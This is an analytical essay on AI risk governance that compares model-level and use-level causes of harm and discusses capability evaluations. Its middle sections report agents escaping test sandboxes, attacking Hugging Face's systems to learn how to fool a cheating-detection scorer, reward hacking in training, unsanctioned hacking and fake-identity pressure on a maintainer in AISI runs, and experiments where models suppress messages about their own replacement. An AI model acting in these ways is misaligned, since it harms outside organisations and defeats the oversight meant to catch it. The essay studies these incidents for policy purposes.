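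The essay argues that reducing one hazard at a time may do little to reduce the harm, and it uses New Orleans as an example. After Hurricane Katrina, the emphasis on broken levees led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

It applies the method to intimate images made or shared without the subject's consent. Companies that compile training data can remove abusive images before any developer uses the data, which helps every model trained on it. Developers can test models and block harmful outputs. Payment companies can refuse to serve websites that sell the images, and search engines can stop listing those sites. A 2025 American law requires platforms to remove the images when a victim gives notice.

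The essay also considers who is best suited to each task, based on their expertise, independence, practical capacity and ability to represent the people affected. For instance, a developer can build the filter, but organisations that work with victims may be better at deciding what it should block. The essay recommends that companies that deploy AI involve outside experts in assessing the risks of their own uses, rather than every risk the model might pose.

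This is more useful than saying that everything contributes, because it gives people specific tasks. But the Katrina example doesn't compare the levees with the alternatives, and a list of causes can't show whether better public services would have saved more lives for the same money or the levees were still the best purchase.

Starting from harm also works best when people know which harms to look for. Victims of image abuse can describe what happened to them. But if a model develops a new way of breaking into hospital networks, there may be no victims yet, and officials may not think to investigate it until a test reveals the skill. According to the essay, good governance should work back from harm instead of forwards from a hazard, but the downstream engineers whom McDermid and colleagues describe do both, and that seems better for AI too.

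### Deciding where to spend effort

Saying that model and setting both matter can seem to settle the dispute without helping anyone decide what to do. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* lists several causes of the 2005 explosion at an oil refinery in Texas City, including flawed management, a control board that gave operators inaccurate information, a relief system not designed for a large release of liquid, and trailers too close to dangerous equipment. All of these may have contributed, but a refinery manager with a limited budget still has to decide what to fix first. Likewise, supporters and opponents of rules on AI models can agree that harm has many causes without changing their positions on the rules.

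If a clothes shop and a hospital rent the same model, differences in risk between them come from their settings, which is a reason to give the hospital stricter duties. Terren (2025) makes a similar point about employers in *Beyond Safe Models*. He objects that the EU's AI Act gives the same risk classification to a multinational with its own lawyers and auditors as to a small recruitment platform that uses an off-the-shelf tool with little oversight.

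But the factor that varies most isn't always the best one to change. Shuttles launched in different weather, and the cold helps explain why Challenger was lost when earlier flights had survived, but NASA redesigned the booster joint, which made every later flight safer. Terren describes a hiring system that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges, and attributes the harm to biased past decisions and poor oversight rather than to a technical failure. Yet a model that has learned this bias may repeat it at every employer that uses the model. Correcting the model could help all of them without waiting for each one to improve its oversight.

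Whether a safeguard is worth its cost also depends on which others are already in place. In the earlier example, a company that lets a model run its network had an expected loss of $10,000 a year, from a 2% chance of a mistaken wipe command and a 10% chance that the backups then fail. Suppose testing the backups costs $500 a year and reduces the 10% to 1%, which saves $9,000. Tighter permissions cost $1,000 a year and reduce the 2% to 0.5%, which saves $7,500. Either is worth buying alone. But once the company tests its backups, its expected loss is $1,000, and tighter permissions would save $750 of that, less than they cost.

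The developer has to consider more than one company. If retraining the model would halve mistaken commands, it would save this company $5,000 a year, assuming no other safeguards. Across 10,000 similar companies, it would save $50 million a year. An expensive change to the model can therefore be worthwhile even when each customer has a cheaper solution, especially if many customers won't adopt that solution. This calculation works only when people can estimate the probabilities, which is much harder for rare disasters.

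What people can still change after release also matters, and that depends on whether the developer runs the model for its customers or publishes the weights.

| Safeguard | If the developer runs the model | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | The developer can train a replacement | The developer can change only future models |
| Trained refusals | The developer can update them | Anyone can try to remove them from a copy |
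| Filters and monitoring | The developer can update them | Anyone who runs a copy can leave them out |
| Permissions | Customers can tighten them | Honest users can tighten them, but criminals won't |
| Defences elsewhere, such as repaired software | The people at risk can improve them | The people at risk can improve them |

Leveson's account of control helps explain the differences. To control a process, someone needs a goal, a way to affect the process, an understanding of how it behaves, and a way to observe its state. An email scanner can see the malicious link that a phisher hides from the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer meets two of these conditions, because it can no longer see what users ask the model or cut off their access.

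System safety engineers also generally prefer to deal with hazards through design. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* recommends eliminating hazards or making them much less likely by, for example, replacing dangerous materials, separating parts that could affect each other, and adding interlocks that block unsafe actions. For AI, replacing a dangerous material might mean giving the clothes shop a smaller model that can't break into networks. Separating parts might mean keeping the backup system away from billing. The first changes the model and the second changes its setting, so a preference for design doesn't automatically favour model-level rules.

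Speed also matters, because control takes time to have an effect. A developer may be able to suspend a criminal's account in minutes, whereas a hospital may need months to install repaired software. The hospital can start improving its defences at any time, but that won't protect it from an attack that comes before it has finished.

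## Has AI done harm before deployment?

The causal claim is that no harm happens until somebody uses a model, so one clear counterexample would refute it. The best candidate is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. It grew out of an internal OpenAI test that Hugging Face had no part in. The main model involved had no customers and was never going to have any.

### How a test became an attack

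OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several of its models with ExploitGym, in which a model gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. The company started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributes the attack mainly to a research model that only OpenAI staff could use. The company's technical report of the same day adds that a few employees used this model for research, and that OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The company never intended to release it. OpenAI's first account gave a different impression in July, when Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted the company as blaming GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable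 "pre-release" model. The difference matters because somebody might check a model before a planned release, and no release was planned for this one.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved ran the internal model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. Both models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. It had also left out the standing instructions and automatic reviews that restrain its commercial products.

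The isolation failed, and agents reached both the internet and one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. More than 90% of the 533 agents that METR found active on the board at the time soon joined in, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused, including one that wrote that the others were doing something clearly unethical and that it would not take part.

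The agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's users. They took credentials, read limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data to places where anyone could download it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, but found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. The harm was modest, but a person who did the same could expect to be prosecuted.

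Hugging Face didn't know at first who was responsible for the attack on its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack with its own test only on 20 July, and said so publicly on 21 July.

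The trouble had begun more than two months earlier, in training. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet needed linked files it couldn't reach, and it tried to get onto the internet without permission. It failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity crashed a service OpenAI's researchers relied on. OpenAI investigated, closed the weaknesses it found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of the warnings and failed to act on others.

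### What caused it

METR's investigators concluded that many of the agents had worked out their answers by cheating before they attacked Hugging Face. These agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had, and the attack did not improve their scores. Before METR reached its conclusions, Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets, and had quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

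The causes that OpenAI names include some of each kind.

| Kind of cause | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Capability | Agents discovered previously unknown flaws, combined them, and built on one another's work over several days |
| Propensity | Training had reinforced some cheating; agents rarely gave up, contacted one another without permission and adopted one another's goals |
| Context | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks; safeguards were off; some agents had far larger budgets for reasoning than customers get; staff did not act on early warnings |

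The evidence on propensity comes from training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI later searched the written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that this kind of cheating, a form of reward hacking, had become more common during the run. The company says only that this "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. METR could not check the explanation because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effects of training. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

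Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Part of that gap may exist only because agents that solve their task leave, which gives them less time to post. But METR also says that agents usually started looking for a way to cheat because their task was impossible. It reports that ExploitGym's designers put the share of impossible tasks at 30–40%, higher than the 22% that went unsolved.

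Persistence is hard to place in the table because it is partly an ability and partly an inclination. OpenAI trained the model to keep going because long jobs require it, but an impossible task is dangerous only to the extent that an agent won't give up on it. In most arguments about use-based regulation, a developer provides the model and a customer provides the context. Here OpenAI provided both. It decided what to reward in training, which tasks to set and which safeguards to leave out, so it was also responsible for the causes in the bottom row.

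METR's account has limits. Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. There were more than a thousand very long records, too many for the investigators to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR says it can't rule out that these agents misled it. That possibility weakens its conclusions about motive more than its count of messages.

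### Other tests that reached outsiders

Tests by other developers have also affected systems outside the test. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems.

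Meta and Google have disclosed breaches during evaluations as well. Google's model reportedly stopped on its own in all three of its cases. If so, the model's tendencies limited the damage after the test setup failed to do so. But a model can stop for several reasons, such as recognising that it has left the test or running out of ideas, and only the first would give some reassurance that it would stop next time.

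The problem is harder to blame entirely on one careless company when several developers are involved. We still can't tell from this pattern whether models or settings matter more, because the companies had similar models and tested them in similar ways.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether. They allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to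 press one of them for approval, but the maintainer refused.

AISI has found no real-world harm from these runs, so they aren't a second case against the causal claim. But they are useful for examining how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from the setting, because AISI gave several models the same challenge.

### Keeping the model and changing the setting

If a model's behavior depends mostly on its setting, the same model should behave very differently in a different one. OpenAI tested something close to this after the attack, measuring how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The model had either the brief, generic instructions that OpenAI gives to research models or the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product. OpenAI reports that the rate "can drop over 100x" with the commercial setup. With a drop that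 large, a model that had misbehaved in half its runs would do so in fewer than one in 200.

This is the best single piece of evidence for the context view, with some reservations. "Can drop" may describe the best result and not a typical one, and the technical report calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its tests. It does not name the model it tested, which may not be the one behind most of the attack. OpenAI says it deactivated and locked away that model afterwards. Even so, the effect could still be large if it turned out to be much smaller than reported.

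OpenAI had also changed the setting in early July, with a much worse result. Before restarting its tests, it replaced the service that agents had been misusing, which wiped their message board, and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Agents resumed work on the evening of 7 July. By the following afternoon, some were again communicating without permission, and they soon got back onto the internet. The internal model took part both before and after the repairs.

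Blocking a known weakness leaves a persistent and capable agent with the same reason to look for another. New instructions may keep it from looking at all, but only if its training has made it likely to follow them, so even the hundredfold drop depends partly on the model.

Monitoring depends less on the model's cooperation. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR's investigators, who did not study safeguards in detail, thought the missing filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI made its claim with hindsight, having improved its monitors after learning what to look for. But before the attack it already monitored many of its training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, and it had not extended that monitoring to these tests.

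Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at AISI ran a more systematic experiment in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They built 11 artificial workplaces in which a model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, the model chose which messages to show a chief executive, and could suppress one that recommended getting rid of the AI. The researchers varied 12 features of each workplace independently, such as whether the model had a stated goal or faced replacement, and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models.

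They expressed the results as odds, the chance that the model misbehaves divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds of misbehaviour = exp(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂)

Here *b* stands for a particular model in a particular workplace, and each *c* is the effect of one feature. Because the effects are added inside the exponential, they multiply the odds of misbehavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conflict between the model's goal and its employer's doubles those odds. A model that would otherwise misbehave in 1% of runs then does so in about 2%, while one that starts at 10% rises to about 18%. The same change to the workplace therefore adds much more misbehavior with the second model.

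Four features of the setting had the largest effects: a stated goal, a conflict between the model's goals and people's, an explicit instruction not to misbehave, and instructions about whether to act independently. A company can control all four without retraining the model. But Järviniemi and colleagues also found that models differed considerably in how they responded, and that more capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflicts. The experiment is weak evidence of how common misbehaviour is in practice, because the first versions of the workplaces typically produced none and the researchers had to adjust them until some appeared. Much of the misbehaviour they then saw was fairly mild.

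### Keeping the setting and changing the model

The reverse test is to put several models in the same setting. If harm came only from context, changing the model should make little difference. Three of these comparisons involve GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulation: completed an attack nobody had asked for | 6.3% of runs | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% of runs |
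| AISI's live runs: took unsanctioned action against real targets | 1 of 35 runs | Claude Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs |
| OpenAI's own test: went beyond the authorised target | 48% of the time | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such attacks more than four times as often as Sol. The targets were outside the task AISI had set. The attacks were simulated, so nobody was at risk.

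The difference between the models isn't a pure measure of propensity. Astra was a pre-release version with its hacking filters off, so if Sol had kept any of its filters, they would explain part of the gap. AISI also counted completed attacks, and Astra is much better at hacking, so it would complete more of them even if both models tried equally often. The gap could therefore reflect propensity, skill or both. The distinction matters to a developer deciding what to fix, but hardly matters to a potential victim.

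The live runs come closer to equal conditions, since AISI allowed internet access and disabled the hacking filters for both models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, but that overstates the difference because most of the 17 came from a single agent's sustained effort. It is fairer to compare the share of runs with at least one unsanctioned action, which was 21% for Mythos 5 (nine runs) and 3% for Sol (one run, which included both of its actions). If the two models were equally prone to such actions and every run were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in 50.

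However, the runs were not fully independent, so one bad run could lead to more. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it left. AISI also made mistakes in the instructions for some runs, which led agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the task. AISI does not break these runs down by model, and if Mythos 5 got more of them than other models did, it would look worse than it is.

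According to OpenAI's account of the same runs, the instructions also didn't explain how agents could use the open internet, though they listed which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards and the missing guidance on internet use. AISI accepts that its design partly enabled the behaviour, but says the faulty instructions don't fully explain it, because in some runs an agent went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. The other five models took no catalogued actions of this kind in their combined 44 runs, which may mean that they were better behaved or just less capable.

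OpenAI's own results put Sol and Astra in the opposite order. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's system card, the safety report it published with Astra, also describes Astra as better at respecting security boundaries. In tests of browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely to take actions such as making unauthorised payments or getting around controls. Socket sells software security, so it benefits from alarm about attacks, and OpenAI benefits from good results for its new model. But the system card also includes unfavourable results from outside tests, in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of public software.

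Both sets of results could be right. OpenAI was training its newer models to stay within their task, and that training may work better in situations like OpenAI's own tests than in AISI's simulation. If so, whether Sol or Astra is safer depends on what the model has been asked to do. This supports the context view, although the large difference between models in each test fits that view less well.

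### Is a test a use?

People who hold the context view have a good reply to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI ran the model, told it to hack something, switched off safeguards, set tasks that nobody had solved, and relied on a flawed barrier. On this view, a test is a use and the developer is the user, so the attack shows what happens when someone applies a dangerous capability in a badly secured setting. Much of OpenAI's response fits this reading. It strengthened its sandboxes, restricted internet access, extended its monitoring, and wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run. But it also began training its models to stop safely when a task is broken, which changes the model rather than the setting.

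The reply is right about who was responsible for the test, but it supports the causal claim only if the test counts as a "use". In the ordinary sense of the word, the test was not a use, because OpenAI ran the agents only to find out what they could do, not to obtain the hidden strings of text.

OpenAI did ask its models to attack software, so perhaps a hacking test is a special case. Suppose a company hires a locksmith to open a safe in its workshop. He can't, so he leaves through an unlocked door and breaks into the shop across the road to look for a manual. The company should have locked the door, and it did hire him to open something. But he used his skill to break into a shop that nobody had asked him to enter, and a different locksmith might have reported that the safe wouldn't open.

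The first improvised messages in May came from a training task, not a hacking test. The task needed a protein database file that the agents couldn't open. On 13 May, an agent looking for that file used a Hugging Face user's login token, which somebody had exposed online, to search the company's site, though nobody had asked it to hack anything. No damage has been reported, and OpenAI has not linked the incident to the attack in July. The incident counts as harm from use, or as trespass from use, only if training counts as use. If use is defined that broadly, the claim that harm comes from use is nearly true by definition.

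The word "context" has a similar problem. A cautious assessor describing the context of OpenAI's test on 7 July would have listed a small group of expert staff, a legitimate purpose, no internet access and no contact between agents. Within about a day, the agents had changed the last two conditions. Context usually means the conditions people choose before they run a model. In this test, the model's own abilities helped determine what it could reach, so nobody could have fully described the relevant context without knowing a good deal about those abilities.

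Running a model is different from applying it to a job in the outside world. Every known case of harm from a model required somebody to run it, so the causal claim holds if "use" just means running the model. The attack on Hugging Face refutes the stronger claim that somebody must first apply the model to an outside job, because OpenAI had given its agents a closed exercise that Hugging Face was not part of.

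## Can danger be measured without naming a use?

According to the epistemic claim, nobody can tell in advance how dangerous a model is without naming a context, even if the model can do harm before anyone gives it a job. Developers and government institutes try anyway, using dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause a particular severe harm or help someone else cause it. Whether the claim is right depends on how much context these tests assume and how well their results apply outside the test.

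### How a capability evaluation works

Most evaluations follow four steps:

1. Choose a harm and describe how it might come about.
2. Build a harmless task that needs the same skills.
3. Get the best performance out of the model.
4. Compare the result with a threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes all four steps for biological weapons. For known weapons, Anthropic imagines people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it imagines a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Testers have therefore specified an attacker before they test the model.

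Nobody can let a model make a real weapon to see whether it works, so testers use stand-in tasks. In one, the model answers virology questions that include images. In another, it designs DNA fragments meant to get past the checks that testers assume gene-synthesis companies run on orders. In the most ambitious, six pairs, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease.

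A model that refuses to answer gets a low score no matter how much it knows. Anthropic therefore ran many of the tests on a version of Mythos 5 without the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests, and human testers generally had web search and research tools. This setup assumes an attacker who has bypassed the refusals, perhaps by stealing the model's weights, and who knows how to use a model well.

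For the virology questions, Anthropic used the average score of human experts, 0.221, as its threshold. Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On two longer virology tasks, where the threshold was 0.80, it scored 0.91 and 0.77. The 0.77 was slightly below the score of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Mythos 5's answers were shorter and left out small steps that the marking scheme rewarded, so Anthropic did not conclude that it knew less.

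None of these scores was decisive on its own. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons because the model did well overall and the company had no compelling reason to think otherwise. A company that required proof of danger before acting could have reached the opposite decision from the same results.

Every step of such an evaluation depends on context, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but that context is an imagined attack rather than any particular customer's use.

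### An attack on an undefended network

Hacking tests can be more realistic, because a simulated computer network runs much the same software as a real one. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which a model attacks in 32 steps, from looking around to taking full control. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

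In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. This is weak evidence of improvement, because with so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much by chance more than a third of the time.

A second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment, gives better evidence. The April version never completed it, but the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had already warned that the April failures did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the part of the simulation that resembled an ordinary office network.

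These simulations are easier than real attacks. The model starts with access to a network that has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but can't say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The missing defences could matter a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 32 steps had a 3% chance of alerting a guard who would end the attack. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on an unguarded network would then succeed about 23% of the time. With a 10% chance per step, it would succeed about 2% of the time. Real alarms are not independent, and a model might learn to avoid them. Still, the same skill could be a much more serious threat to one company than to another, depending on its defences, as supporters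 of the context view would expect.

The tests also understate ability in some ways. AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, although performance was still improving. For a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens and uses simple software around the model. Without the token limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit is useful for comparing models from year to year, but it makes the results a poor guide to what a patient attacker with a large budget could achieve.

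### Novices in a laboratory

Unlike hacking, making a virus requires skilled work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with that work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups: 77 used language models and the internet, and 76 used the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory, where staff gave them goals but no instructions.

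The core sequence was to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence. At growing cells, 69% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, though chance could explain that gap.

Too few people finished for these figures to be very informative. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence. With the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. In this model, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For a task that 20% of beginners would complete without AI, this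 would mean about 28% complete it with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%.

Other results also suggested that AI helped modestly. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and the AI users came to see the models as less helpful as the study went on. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

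This trial is some of the best evidence for the epistemic claim. The models had outperformed experts on written tests of biology, yet they gave beginners in a laboratory little or no measurable help with the full sequence. Anyone judging the danger from the written tests alone would probably have overestimated what a beginner could do with the models. AI companies would welcome this result, and one of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry group. But the researchers registered their main comparison in advance, and the people judging the laboratory work did not know which group had done it.

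### Experts with a newer model

Four months after Hong and colleagues published their results, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, though much less clearly than earlier models had. Anthropic's assessment and the laboratory trial's results can both be true, even though they may seem to conflict.

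Hong and colleagues studied beginners working alone, while Anthropic was describing teams with money and scientific training. When chemists tested Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model gave more help to users with more expertise. An expert can discard a wrong answer that a beginner may spend a week acting on, and can then ask a better question.

The models were also different. Participants in the trial used those available in mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do.

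The two groups of researchers also measured different things. A beginner in the trial succeeded only if the cells survived or the DNA sequence was correct. Most of Anthropic's evidence on what people could do with the model's help comes from experts who judged the quality of written plans. In the exercise on rice, two of the three teams without specialists in plant disease beat all three teams that had them. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

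Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is possible, but all six teams had the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. If the six teams were equally good, teams without specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five.

Nobody at Anthropic could check whether the biological designs would work either. The company gives less weight to impressive test results partly for this reason, and partly because it has found that AI models generally do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. Its statement about well-resourced attackers is therefore an informed judgement rather than a measurement. The laboratory trial doesn't refute that judgement, but it is a reason to be cautious about it, especially where a plan depends on difficult manual work.

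### The same model with different scores

A model's score also depends on the software that testers build around it, often called a harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. It doesn't test for danger, but it shows how much a harness can change a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

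ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, got the lower score with its standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model selects. It got the higher score with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. With little reasoning effort, Astra's scores were even further apart, at 17.5% with the first harness and 98.0% with the second. The second harness was also cheaper to run, so higher spending doesn't explain the gap.

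OpenAI had complained about this before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% in the official harness, according to The Decoder. OpenAI argued that a test always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, because the standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, while the other setup shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

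Testing models under equal conditions helps people choose between them. For safety, a model's score in the best setup tested usually matters more, because attackers will use whatever setup works best and may find a better one after testing. A developer that tested a model's hacking skill in a poor setup could honestly report a low score and release a dangerous model.

The rules for marking can matter as much as the harness. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon therefore depended on how METR counted such attempts.

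| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Excluding the cheating leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

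Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether Sol can do a programmer's work, since an employer wants a working program and not a stolen answer. But if the question is whether Sol could escape from a badly built test environment, extracting hidden files is part of the skill being tested. Testers therefore have to decide which danger they are testing for before they can mark the answers. The result also reflects both Sol's ability and its inclination to cheat, since METR would have got a clearer estimate from an equally skilled model that was less inclined to cheat.

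METR still judged, from OpenAI's other test results and the general trend in AI progress, that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Working out the marginal risk

A reliable score would still not show how much more harm people could do with the model than without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to work this out for models whose weights anyone can download. An assessor first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences against it. Next, the assessor looks for evidence that open models add to that risk and considers how easily people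 could defend against the added risk. Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions.

Suppose criminals try to lock small clinics out of their files and demand a ransom. They make 2,000 serious attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $200,000 (all these numbers are invented). Then someone publishes a model that helps criminals make more attempts and succeed more often. Later, the clinics use the same model to find their own weaknesses.

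| Situation | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successful attacks | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open model | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | $20 million |
| Open model, same defences | 3,000 | 6% | 180 | $36 million |
| Open model, better defences | 3,000 | 4% | 120 | $24 million |

The model adds $16 million a year if the clinics do nothing and $4 million if they improve their defences. An assessor who looked only at the model's hacking score would miss this difference. The result also depends on guesses about how many criminals would try and how quickly clinics would react, and no test of the model can provide those figures.

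Kapoor and colleagues used the method to examine seven published studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They also worked through two cases themselves. They found that open models added considerable risk when used to make intimate images without consent, since people were already using them for this and the harm was well documented. They judged that open models added little risk at the time in the automated search for software flaws, for which both attackers and defenders already had tools.

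That second judgement depended on the assumptions, made at the time, that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. By April 2026 Mythos Preview could search for flaws and carry out much of an attack, so an assessor would have to re-examine both assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues had stated them openly, which makes them easier to re-examine and is a point in favour of the method.

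Kapoor and colleagues recognise that the method covers only known risks. They set aside AI takeover scenarios, and the method deals with deliberate misuse, so it would have been of little use before the attack on Hugging Face, where no criminal was involved. The method also requires comparing a model with other tools, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still do not do this systematically.

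### A baseline that moves

The baseline keeps changing as open models improve. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

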